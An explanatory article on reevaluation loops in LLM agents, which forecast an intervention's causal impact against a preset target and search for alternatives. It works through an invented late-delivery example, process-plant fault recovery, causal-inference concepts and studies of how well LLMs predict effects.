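# Reevaluation loops in LLM agents: checking a recommended intervention's predicted impact and searching for alternatives

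## What a reevaluation loop does

In a reevaluation loop, an AI system checks an action before recommending it. The system predicts what the action would achieve, compares the prediction with a preset minimum, and looks for a different action if the prediction falls short. The systems that run these loops are LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, to take actions as well as write text.

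A reevaluation loop adds a forecast and a test after an agent chooses an action and before the action is carried out. Most LLM agents run a simpler cycle, which *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes. A surrounding program gathers the context, the model reads it and picks an action, and the program carries out the action, appends the result and repeats the cycle. The task ends when the model replies without naming an action. This cycle doesn't require the model to forecast what an action will do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the effects of an agent's actions, describes many current agents as largely reactive. A web agent may choose a link without predicting where it leads, and a coding agent may patch a file without simulating how the patch affects the running program.

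The design has no standard name. It is called lookahead or simulation in the loop, and *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) calls it a "validator-reprompting" loop.

### The five parts

In an invented example, a company delivers 25% of its orders late, and an agent has to cut that share by at least 5 percentage points. The agent's proposer, usually an LLM, suggests an intervention, which is an action on the world that the agent could recommend. It first suggests sending reminders to staff. The predictor, which could be the same LLM, a simulator, a statistical model of past orders or a small trial, then estimates the result. It forecasts that 23% of orders would be late with the reminders and 25% without them, a predicted impact of 2 points. This is below the 5-point target, so the loop rejects the reminders.

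The proposer then receives the rejected candidate and its forecast, and suggests an earlier daily cut-off for orders as an alternative. The predictor forecasts 19% late, an impact of 6 points, which passes. The stopping rule ends the loop, and the agent recommends the earlier cut-off. If nothing had passed, the rule would have ended the loop after a fixed number of attempts or a fixed time.

In the pseudocode below, the outcome is the share of orders that arrive on time, so higher is better. If the company does nothing, that share is 75%.

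```
baseline = predict(state, no_intervention)
tried = []

while budget_remains():
    candidate = propose(goal, state, tried)
    if candidate is None:
        break
    impact = predict(state, candidate) - baseline
    if impact >= target:
        return RECOMMEND(candidate, impact)
    tried.append((candidate, impact))

return NO_CANDIDATE_PASSED(tried)
```

Both terms of the subtraction are forecasts. The baseline is what would happen without the intervention, which may differ from today's figure. For example, if a holiday rush is about to end, lateness will fall whether or not anyone sends a reminder. The predicted impact is therefore a claim about cause and effect, and is harder to estimate than next month's lateness.

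The proposer uses the list called `tried` to make its second proposal without simply guessing again. The list records that reminders fell 3 points short, which suggests looking for something that changes the schedule itself. An ordinary agent loop has no such structure. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that writes a fix for a software bug, runs the tests, and immediately tries a different fix, with no diagnosis of why the first one failed, no limit on the number of alternatives and no procedure for passing the problem to someone else.

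A limit on the loop matters because each rejection sends the program back to the proposer. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual limits (maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets, recursion limits) and warns that the agent can keep calling models and tools forever if none of them covers the path that feeds results back.

The last line is the exit for when no candidate passes, where the agent reports that none did. It can still report the best candidate it found, as long as it also reports that the candidate missed the target. Many designs omit this exit. One is WebDreamer, the web agent that Gu, Zhang and colleagues built in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). At each step, an LLM samples several candidate actions and discards the irrelevant ones. An LLM then writes a short description of what each remaining action would change on the page, and another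 prompt scores the imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations and executes the action with the highest average. It predicts results before acting, but it has no target to check them against, so it always chooses an action. A delivery agent built this way, with only the reminders (2 points) and a poster in the canteen (say 1 point) to choose from, would go ahead with the reminders.

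Some earlier web agents, described in *WebATLAS* (2025), come closer by executing only actions whose scores clear a threshold. But those scores rate whether the agent is "on track", rather than how much an action would change the world. The option to reject every proposed action has a precedent in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a framework for describing LLM agents. In its decision cycle, an agent proposes actions, evaluates them, and then either selects one or rejects them all and proposes more.

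### The loop in a process plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) run nearly the whole loop in *From Detection to Action*. They study how to respond when something in a process plant breaks. Operators then face floods of alarms and incomplete evidence, and must quickly find a safe way back to normal operation.

The system splits the work among several agents, some LLMs and some rule-based. After monitoring detects a fault, a planning agent looks for a low-risk path from the plant's current state to an acceptable one. An action agent turns that path into commands, either discrete ones or changes to a controller's setpoint. A digital twin (a simulated copy of the plant) runs the commands. A validator then applies fixed rules to check that the commands respect the plant's interlocks (built-in locks against dangerous combinations), keep the plant within its operating limits, and are physically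 achievable. If any check fails, a reprompting agent sends the problem back for another try. If no plan passes within a set time, control goes to a conventional safety system.

The last step is the plant's version of `NO_CANDIDATE_PASSED`, the result when no option meets the target. A delivery company can take a few days to decide what to do next, but a faulty reactor needs an immediate response, so the plant's loop needs a default action ready in case the search fails.

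Unlike the check in the delivery example, the validator's test is a list of conditions that the plant must satisfy after the action, and it doesn't subtract what would have happened otherwise. That makes sense for faults, where doing nothing is already unacceptable. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives a fuller list for a simulated run: limited exposure to unsafe conditions, the time taken to reach a safe state, whether the recovery lasts, and whether valves and pumps stay within their physical limits. The tutorial also requires that the plant, not the LLM, define an admissible recovery. The proposer likewise can't change the company's target of 5 points, because if it could lower the target whenever it ran out of ideas, it would always succeed.

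Vyas and colleagues tested the system on two simulated processes, a batch mixing unit and a continuously stirred reactor, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. In both processes, the agents found valid recovery decisions quickly enough for the process. This is good evidence that the loop can run to completion under time pressure with cheap models. The tests don't show how well it would work on a physical plant, where the twin is only approximately right.

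### Self-refinement and replanning

Two better-known techniques look like this loop and do something else.

Self-refinement improves a text. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), an LLM writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. If the delivery agent did this with its memo recommending staff reminders, it might notice that the memo doesn't say who sends the reminders or how often, and add names and a timetable. That would improve the memo, but the reminders would still cut late deliveries by 2 points.

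*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator limited to the agent's own transcript can be sufficient only if the transcript contains the facts needed for the verdict. When success depends on real-world outcomes, the transcript lacks those facts, and a powerful LLM's changes almost always look plausible on paper. Making the evaluator stricter doesn't supply the missing facts.

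However, a loop can have all five parts and still be, in substance, self-refinement with a numerical prediction added. If the LLM that proposed the intervention also predicts its impact, and has no new data, its forecast is just more text from the same source. With the right prompt, that LLM still meets Li and colleagues' definition of a text world model, which is a model that predicts the state that would result from a given state and action. But *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found, in a simulated household, that imagined outcomes help largely because they repeat knowledge the agent already had.

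Replanning reacts to a real result. Reflexion, published by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, has an LLM reflect on a failed attempt and store the lesson for the next one. Sumers and colleagues give the example "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". The delivery company would be replanning if it sent reminders for a month, saw lateness settle at 23%, and only then tried the earlier cut-off. The large advantage is that the 23% is measured rather than predicted, but getting it takes a month.

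*Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an anticipatory method that falls between the two. Before each action, its web agent asks the LLM for alternatives in case the first choice is wrong, and puts them on a stack. It then takes the first choice, checks whether the result fits the current subtask, and if not, goes back and takes an alternative from the stack. In one example, the agent has to find a picture frame that a customer bought in November, and the screen shows three November orders. The agent opens one and keeps the other two in reserve. It generates alternatives before acting, as in a reevaluation loop, but it still tests an action by taking it on the real page.

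That works well for the picture frame because opening an order page changes nothing. It would work much less well if the three buttons were labeled "cancel order".

### When the check is worth its cost

Agents often can't undo an action. Gu and colleagues note that many actions on a single shopping site change its state, such as submitting an order, creating an account or altering privacy settings. An agent that searches by trying actions can backtrack in a sandbox, where the experimenter resets the site and replays the steps up to the point of return, but nobody can reset a live shop. An agent that searches by simulating actions avoids this problem because it executes nothing until it has chosen an action.

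*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with an agent trying to escape a room. The agent can try to break down a reinforced metal door or crawl into a narrow air vent, but it can't tell by looking which would work, and it can't undo either attempt. It can send each action either to the real environment or to a model of it. Sending an action to the model adds a predicted result to the agent's record and leaves the real room unchanged. The agent simulates both attempts, learns that the door would hold and that the vent leads out, and only then moves.

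The size of the benefit depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the share of proposals that would fall short, *q* the chance that the check catches such a proposal, and *L* the loss from carrying one out. The check then saves an average of *pqL* per proposal, not counting the value of any better alternative the search finds. This saving must be weighed against the cost of running the check and of rejecting interventions that would have worked. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5. Failed reminders waste perhaps $200 of staff time, so checking them saves $40 on average, and the company might as well just send them. A failed order cut-off could lose $50,000 in customers who don't come back, so checking it saves $10,000 on average.

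The loop depends on *q*, though, and if *q* is poor, the check adds confidence but little protection. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* warns that overly hopeful predictions can lead an agent to attempt something that isn't possible in the current situation, which can have side effects in real systems.

When recovery actions are discrete and infrequent, the fault-tolerant control tutorial recommends checking before issuing any command. For an action that unfolds slowly, it also recommends monitoring while the action runs, to detect when the real trajectory drifts from the predicted one. An earlier order cut-off arguably fits both cases, because the company makes the decision once and customers adjust to it over weeks.

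### Where the design came from

Planning with a model of the environment is much older than language models. Soar, a 1980s program architecture meant to model human problem solving, ran a cycle of proposing actions, ranking them and applying the best. When no action was valid, or several tied, it registered an "impasse" and created a subgoal to resolve it, which is a more ambitious response to failure than most LLM agents have. In the same decade, control engineers were using model predictive control, which Gu and colleagues name as the ancestor of WebDreamer. The controller simulates possible actions over a fixed horizon, scores the results, executes the best action, takes new measurements and starts over. Later work in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, replaced the engineer's equations with "world models" learned from data.

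Reasoning via Planning, by Hao and colleagues, brought LLMs into this line of work in 2023. It used the language model to simulate the environment by predicting the state that each action would lead to, while a search algorithm explored the tree of predicted states. Self-Refine and Reflexion appeared the same year. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that these two mostly improve a single plan without considering alternative actions, and that an agent relying on reflection might retry ten times before concluding that it can't do the task.

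*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) followed with a process-plant version, adding an agent whose only job was to step in when the first corrective action failed validation. In these systems, the surrounding program forces the check. The alternative is to give the agent the simulator as a tool and let it decide when to use it. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, some agents given this choice used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and forcing them to simulate did not reliably improve their results.

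## Defining the target and the effect to be predicted

The loop in the delivery example rejected staff reminders because their predicted effect, 2 points, was below the 5-point target. That comparison is valid only if both numbers cover the same orders over the same period and are measured against the same alternative. Someone therefore has to write down what the predictor is forecasting before its first forecast.

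### What to fix before the first prediction

Medicine has detailed rules for defining the effect of an intervention. The US drug regulator's guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2021), defines a treatment effect as how the outcome compares with what would have happened to the same subjects under a different treatment. A precise description of that effect is called an "estimand", and a trial's sponsor should define it before the trial begins. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists its five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome), the summary measure (such as a mean or a proportion) and the handling of "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome measurement means.

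A reevaluation loop needs all of these, plus a pass mark and some limits. In the delivery example, with invented figures, the list might look like this:

| What to fix | Delivery example | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of orders arriving after the promised 4 days | The company promises 10 days and almost nothing is late |
| Population | All orders from all depots | The agent reports only the depot with the best forecast |
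| Time horizon | Orders placed in the 8 weeks after the change | The forecast covers one quiet week |
| Comparison | The same orders over the same weeks, without the change | The agent compares January with December |
| Target | At least 5 percentage points fewer late orders | Any reduction passes |
| Limits | At most $3 extra per order, no rise in damaged parcels | A private courier for every parcel passes |
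| Later events | An order that the customer cancels after day 4 counts as late | Customers who give up waiting improve the figures |

If the company had told the agent only to "reduce late deliveries", the canteen poster would pass, because it is forecast to reduce them by 1 point. Doing nothing would also pass if the agent could compare a quiet January with the December rush.

This can happen without the proposer cheating. Four depots, three time horizons and two definitions of "late" give it 24 versions of the question, and a worthless candidate will probably look good in at least one. An LLM can also write a sensible-sounding case for whichever version it picks. In the process-plant tutorial, the LLM did not control the definition of an admissible recovery, and the other rows of the table need the same protection as the target.

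A good way to fill in the table is to describe the experiment the company would run if it could. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* recommends treating any study of an intervention that relies on existing records as an attempt to imitate such a "target trial". In the delivery company's trial, a computer might randomly assign each new order to expedited or normal handling with equal odds, starting on Monday, and the company would count late arrivals for 8 weeks.

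Writing the plan out like that exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a log, such as when an order starts to count as expedited. If it counts only once the express van has collected it, orders that stalled in the warehouse and missed the van end up in the ordinary group, and expediting looks better than it is. Researchers often make mistakes of this sort. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies published in 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

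### Association, effect and counterfactual

The predictor also has to answer the right kind of question. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels and gives each its own notation:

```
association      P(y | x)          how often y occurs among cases that had x
intervention     P(y | do(x))      how often y would occur if somebody set x
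counterfactual   P(y_x | x', y')   how often y would have occurred under x,
                                   among cases that in fact had x' and y'
```

For the delivery company, the association is how often expedited orders arrive late. The intervention question is how often orders would arrive late if the company expedited all of them. The counterfactual question is whether a particular order that went by ordinary delivery and arrived late would have been on time if the company had expedited it.

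Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop can't predict this from its sales records alone, because customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises, which may have happened in different circumstances.

A reevaluation loop needs the middle level. When the outcome is lateness, so that lower is better, the predicted impact is

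```
impact = P(late | do(no intervention)) - P(late | do(intervention))
```

The "do" is defined using a structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each variable, that compute each variable from its causes and from background factors outside the model. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. The other equations and the distribution of the background factors stay the same.

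At the delivery company, the equation for "expedited" describes how dispatchers choose which orders to expedite, such as those that look difficult. Setting do(expedite) replaces that equation and expedites every order. The association between expediting and the outcome still reflects the dispatchers' choices, so it can differ from the effect of expediting.

### Why expediting looks harmful

Suppose the agent's next candidate is to expedite every order, at $2 each. The company has a log of 2,000 orders from last year, when dispatchers could expedite an order if they chose to. It has since ended the practice. The log (again invented) records whether each order was easy or hard to deliver:

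| | Expedited | Late | Not expedited | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Hard | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Expediting is associated with less lateness among both easy and hard orders, but with more lateness in the bottom row, which combines the two groups. This is because dispatchers mostly expedited the hard orders, which are often late anyway. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both whether an order is expedited and whether it is late, so the association between expediting and lateness differs from the effect of expediting.

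A loop that used the raw rates would compute an impact of 16 − 25 = −9 points and reject expediting. The error would also affect later proposals, because the loop would add "expediting, −9 points" to its list of failed candidates and the proposer would then avoid similar ones.

When difficulty is the only confounder, the remedy is what Pearl's paper gives as the estimand for exactly this situation. Take the late rate within each kind of order, then weight each kind by its share of all orders:

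```
P(late | do(expedite))     = 0.5 × 5%  + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%
P(late | do(no expedite))  = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%
```

The impact is 7.5 points, which meets the 5-point target. The raw rate for expedited orders uses the same 5% and 30%, but weights them 0.2 and 0.8 because that was the mix of orders the dispatchers happened to expedite.

In the same log, the impact depends on the comparison and the population, so the table has to include both. Last year, when the company expedited half its orders, 410 of 2,000 (20.5%) were late. Compared with that practice, expediting every order reduces lateness by only 3 percentage points and misses the target. But the company no longer expedites any orders, so the right baseline is 25% and the right impact is 7.5 points. The impact is 5 points among easy orders and 10 among hard ones. Expediting only the hard orders would reduce overall lateness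 to 20%, which just meets the target at half the cost.

Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer. Difficulty is a good variable to adjust for because it exists before the dispatcher decides. But if expediting works partly by getting orders packed sooner, adjusting for how soon they're packed would hide that part of the benefit, because it would compare only orders packed equally fast. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, describe a student who gets no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78. With tutoring, the student would study 9 hours and score 85. Holding study time at 5 hours would leave out whatever part of those 7 marks comes from the extra studying.

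### What the log cannot settle

The 7.5 points depend on the assumption of conditional exchangeability, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* defines as the potential outcomes being independent of the treatment, given the measured variables. Here it means that within the easy orders, and within the hard ones, the dispatchers' choice was unrelated to how late the order would have been anyway.

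That could easily be false. Dispatchers may also have expedited orders that were already running behind, and nobody recorded it. The expedited orders would then have started out worse than the table shows, and the true impact would be larger than 7.5 points. If dispatchers instead gave up on hopeless orders and expedited the ones they could still save, the true impact would be smaller. The log would look the same in both cases. Pearl notes that the assumptions behind the adjustment cannot be tested with data on these three variables alone, so the estimate depends entirely on them.

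A correlation of zero also doesn't mean that an action has no effect. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct two models of a treatment that produce identical records, which show no relationship between treatment and recovery. In one model, giving everyone the treatment leaves recovery at 50%. In the other, it raises recovery to 75%, because the patients it would help are among those who ordinarily never receive it. The paper also proves that, for almost any structural causal model, data from one level of the hierarchy can't answer some questions at the higher levels. Effects can still be estimated, but this requires assumptions from outside the data, such as "difficulty is the only common cause".

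Measuring more variables doesn't solve the separate problem of actions that nobody has tried. Park and Lee describe an imaginary clinic where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. For one setting of the example's parameter, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do. Yet treatment 0 is better, because it would cure 40% of patients if everyone got it, against 30% for treatment 1. Recording each patient's age wouldn't help, because everyone in the same age group got the same treatment, which leaves nothing to compare within either group. The delivery log avoids this problem only because dispatchers were inconsistent, expediting 200 easy orders and not expediting 200 hard ones.

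How much this matters in practice depends on how much the actions in a log vary. *SimBank* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bank's loan applications, so the true result of every possible action can be computed. One of the paper's methods trains a neural network on past cases to predict profit from the case and the action. It then picks the action with the highest predicted profit or, for a question of timing, acts once the predicted gain is large enough. The method was used to decide when the bank should contact its headquarters about a loan. Trained on 100,000 cases with randomly chosen actions, it raised profit 69% above the bank's existing policy. When nearly all the training cases followed that policy (a confounding level of 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1), the gain fell to 5% and varied widely between repeats.

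Encouragingly, performance stayed roughly level up to a confounding level of 0.95 and collapsed only above that, so a small share of random choices was enough to prevent the collapse. A delivery company could get much of the same protection by expediting a few orders at random every week. But 5% of 100,000 cases is still a lot of data, and a company with 2,000 orders would need to randomize a larger share.

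A confounded log can also make the check on the predictor unreliable. De Moor and colleagues tested RealCause, a popular tool that learns from a log to generate the outcomes of actions nobody took. Trained on the heavily confounded cases, it scored a policy of random actions 9% above the bank's policy and the neural network 1% below. In fact, random actions were 24% below the bank's policy and the neural network was 5% above, so the tool ranked them in the wrong order, although its scores were very noisy.

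Even a perfect record of individual orders doesn't show how orders affect each other. Like most researchers in their field, De Moor and colleagues assume that cases are independent, though they acknowledge that shared resources often make this false. The assumption is probably false for deliveries. The 5% and 30% late rates come from a year when the company expedited half its orders. If it expedites all of them, the same vans will have twice as many urgent parcels to carry, and expediting may do little to prevent late deliveries. Reweighting last year's orders can't show at what point that happens.

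### Whether one late order could have been on time

A loop that sets policy for future orders can stop at the intervention level. But a company might also want to know whether express delivery would have saved a particular order, for instance to decide whether to refund the customer. Answering that counterfactual question takes three steps.

Suppose that on one long-distance route, delivery time follows this invented model:

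```
Days = 5 - 2E + U
```

E is 1 if the order goes by express and 0 if not. U is the combined effect of everything else that speeds up or slows down this order, and it averages zero. One order went without express and took 7 days instead of the promised 4.

1. **Abduction** works out the background factors from what happened: 7 = 5 − 0 + U, so U = 2.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for E with the constant 1, as do(E = 1) requires.
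3. **Prediction** runs the changed model with the U from step 1: 5 − 2 + 2 = 5 days.

Express would have saved two days, but the order would still have been a day late. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that without abduction, the procedure answers the intervention question instead, and that without the action step, it gives only an association. Skipping abduction here would wrongly predict an on-time delivery, because an average express order on this route takes 3 days and this order wasn't average.

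The tutoring example from Yang and colleagues is less personal than it looks. Their formula computes the score from tutoring, study time and family income, and contains no U. The student's actual 78 therefore plays no part in the calculation, and every low-income student who got tutoring would score 85. (LLMs often struggle with counterfactual questions, which matters for the choice of predictor.)

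Abduction rarely gives a single value such as U = 2. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes its usual result as a probability distribution over the background factors. If U were the sum of a warehouse delay and a traffic delay, we could infer from the 7 days only that the two delays add up to 2. Knowing the sum would be enough for this model, but not for one in which express orders skip the warehouse queue.

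Papers on LLM agents also use "counterfactual" for things that involve no change to the world. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three uses: changing the evidence the model sees, changing the explanation it considers for the same evidence, and changing an action. Only the last uses the do-operator. In one of their cases, an LLM estimated a hospital patient's probability of death at 0.85, then lowered it to 0.14 after a prompt asking whether the patient's severe acidosis might have a reversible cause. The patient survived, so the new estimate was better, but the drop did not come from any treatment. If a reevaluation loop recorded that drop as predicted impact, it would credit an intervention with a correction to the forecast.

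The harder problem with counterfactuals is that they depend on the assumed model even when the experiments are perfect. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows this by flipping the sign of the background term for some treatments. The same trick works on the delivery model:

```
Days = 5 - 2E + U         express orders take 3 + U days
Days = 5 - 2E + (1-2E)U   express orders take 3 - U days
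```

If U is symmetric around zero, 3 + U and 3 − U have the same distribution. Both models then predict the same distribution of delivery times for ordinary orders and for express ones, so even a randomised trial with a million parcels couldn't tell them apart. But for the order with U = 2, the first model gives 5 days by express, which is still late, while the second gives 1 day, which is easily on time. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) uses the same kind of pair in its proofs. If two models agree on every possible experiment but disagree on a counterfactual, experiments can't determine the answer.

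The first model is more plausible here, because an address that is far for the ordinary van is also far for the express one. That judgement comes from knowing how deliveries work, not from the data. De Lara calls such choices arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2000 dismissed counterfactuals of this kind as "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to interventions. De Lara replies that people need these counterfactuals, because concepts such as harm and individual fairness are defined by what would have happened to a particular person.

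For a loop that chooses what to do next month, Dawid's advice seems right because the target is an average over many orders, which an experiment can test. Refunds are different because they depend on what caused a past outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example, an invented drug that would lower survival from 40% to 25% if everyone took it. Among patients who went without it and died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it, so withholding the drug was hardly ever the reason they died. No experiment could have produced that 2%, because nobody can go back and treat those patients. It comes from the model, so a company that pays refunds on the same kind of reasoning should record which model it used.

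## Choosing what makes the prediction

After setting its target and defining the effect, the company has to choose a predictor. An LLM can forecast the effect of an earlier order cut-off in seconds, using only what it learned in training. The alternatives are slower, but each uses something the LLM lacks, such as past records, a working description of the warehouse or a copy of the dispatch software.

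### Five kinds of predictor

| Predictor | What it adds | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM alone | Nothing beyond its training and the prompt | Seconds per forecast | It picks the plausible direction when the true effect runs the other way |
| A learned model of the environment | Patterns in how this system has changed over time | Years of records and a training run, then very little per forecast | It treats an association as an effect |
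| An engineered simulator | Rules for how the system works, such as packing times and van sizes | Often months of building, then seconds to hours per run | It omits a mechanism or uses wrong settings |
| A causal estimate from data | Results of similar past actions, adjusted for confounders | A log in which similar cases got different actions | Nobody recorded a confounder, or too few cases are comparable |
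| A trial run in a copy | The behavior of the actual software or equipment | A copy, and a way to reset it | The copy lacks something live, such as customers who react |

To predict the effect of the earlier cut-off, a learned model would forecast the next 8 weeks from the company's daily orders, staffing and lateness. A simulator would move orders through packing and loading using rules an engineer wrote. A causal estimate would compare depots that had already moved their cut-off with similar depots that hadn't. A trial run would feed last month's orders into a second copy of the dispatch software, much as a software agent can rerun a failed task from the step that went wrong. The trial run would show which van each order gets, but not whether customers would order earlier or go to a competitor.

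The company can also combine predictors. The LLM could discard hopeless candidates, such as the canteen poster, and a simulator could check the rest. This avoids many simulator runs when most proposals are bad. But the LLM might discard a good intervention that sounds bad, and no later check would recover it.

### How well LLMs predict effects unaided

That danger depends on how often LLMs get effects wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four LLMs on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. In 26 cases, the LLM had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. The other 14 were yes/no questions. Each LLM answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers in total.

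The LLMs were right 79.6% of the time, while three human annotators scored between 63% and 65%. The LLMs' average combines 98.7% on the yes/no questions with 69.3% on the direction questions. The second figure is much more informative because the right answer to all 14 yes/no questions is "no", so a model that always said no would have scored 100% on them.

GPT-5.2 scored 94% on direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 62% and GPT-4.1 52%. One of the hardest cases, with only 39% of answers correct, was a set of Israeli daycare centers that fined parents for picking up their children late. Lateness increased because parents treated the fine as a price. A delivery agent could easily make the same mistake with a plan to fine late drivers, and its loop would record a large predicted improvement.

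Asking again doesn't help much. Taking the majority of ten answers raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". The paper's author, He, attributes such reversals to strong intuitions. The wording may also contribute, because the questions ask what would have happened without the policy. If smaller classes raise test scores, the right answer is that scores would have decreased, and a model that overlooks the "not" in the question answers "increase". This would help explain why the models did no better on obvious cases (68%) than on counterintuitive ones (69%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 27 points on the obvious cases and 14 on the counterintuitive ones, which also fits this explanation. A loop can avoid the problem by asking separately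 for the outcomes with and without the policy and subtracting them in code.

The models' accuracy on the direction questions also fell from 72% with a plain prompt to 34% when the prompt added that some analysts thought the policy had no effect. In a loop, the proposer's argument for its own idea could sway the predictor in a similar way, so the predictor should probably see the intervention and the data without the argument.

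GPT-5.2's score suggests that strong models make few mistakes about the direction of well-known effects. A loop also has to predict the size of an impact well enough to tell 2 points from 6, for a company whose results aren't in any model's training data.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, examined the reasoning behind such predictions. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if the US had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. An LLM judge breaks each answer into claims and counts how many of the causal links between them the answer supports. It also marks the answer against a list of points a good explanation should cover. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 did best of six models with 64.6 out of 100, and GLM-5.1 did worst with 52.0. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's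 score to 67.3.

These scores measure whether an explanation is coherent, so 64.6 doesn't mean that 64.6% of the predictions would come true. The types of failure are more useful for a loop. Among answers that scored below 60, between 49% and 70%, depending on the model, had a causal gap. For example, an answer might predict that an earlier cut-off reduces lateness without saying that the warehouse could then pack the orders the same day, which is the step a manager could check. Weak answers also drifted from the premise, in 14.5% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the other models. An example would be a forecast for an earlier cut-off that also assumes extra staff without saying so, which makes it a forecast for a different intervention.

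A predictor also has to respond to the details of the case. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) edited the records of 224 cancer patients and checked whether six models changed their treatment recommendations. One edit reversed a tumor marker, another added a failed earlier treatment, and others added or removed surgery. A recommendation scored 1 if it changed in the direction Turk had specified beforehand, 0.5 if the model acknowledged the edit without acting on it, and 0 if nothing changed.

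Average scores for sensitivity to edits ranged from 0.31 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Grok 4.20. The models responded fairly well to a failed earlier treatment (0.58 to 0.87) but hardly at all to a change in surgery (0.04 to 0.17). A more conventional score, based on how closely recommendations for the unedited records matched those of expert oncologists, ranked the models almost in reverse, with Grok last. With only six models, this reversal could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

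The surgery result probably overstates how badly the models failed. Annotators flagged 29 of the 49 surgery edits they checked as medically incoherent, such as curative surgery added to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored such an edit scored 0. Turk reports that the failure persists among the coherent edits, but that finding rests on only 20 answers across six models.

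In a second test, the models had to look up each patient's record section by section. Five of the six then responded better to the surgery edits, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising from 0.07 to 0.27. GPT-5.4 read the same sections as the others but stayed at 0.05. So a predictor can have access to the right record without using it in its forecast.

A company can test a predictor the same way Turk tested recommendations. If the company tells the predictor that a depot already has the earlier cut-off, the predicted impact of introducing one should fall to zero.

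### Estimating effects from similar past cases

A program can give an LLM information it lacks by looking up what happened when people tried the same action before. *Causal-Aware LLM Agents for PHM Co-Pilots* (Kirubanandan, 2025) describes an agent that recommends engine repairs this way. GPT-4 Turbo reads the engine's sensors and operating settings, names the likely fault and suggests repairs. The program then finds the 20 most similar episodes in a collection of 10,500 and uses them to estimate how much each repair raises the chance of fixing the fault. It ranks the repairs by that estimate.

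The estimate has to deal with confounding, because engines that get a repair tend to be in worse condition to begin with, like the hard orders that dispatchers expedited. Kirubanandan uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with the model's observed errors:

```
effect = (m1 - m0) + T/e × (Y - m1) - (1-T)/(1-e) × (Y - m0)
```

Here m1 and m0 are the predicted outcomes with and without the action, Y is the actual outcome, and T is 1 if the case got the action and 0 if not. The probability that a case like this one gets the action is e. The program evaluates the formula for each case and averages the results.

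The 1,000 easy orders in the delivery log illustrate the correction. Dispatchers expedited 200 of them, so e is 0.2, and 10 of the 200 were late. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 8% of expedited easy orders are late, which would be 16 of the 200, or 6 more than the log records. Each expedited order counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the correction is −30 orders per 1,000, or −3 points, which lowers the estimate from 8% to the correct 5%. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or e is right, as long as the log records every confounder.

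The same correction can be very unstable with 20 cases. If only one of them got the repair, e is about 0.05 and that case counts 20 times.

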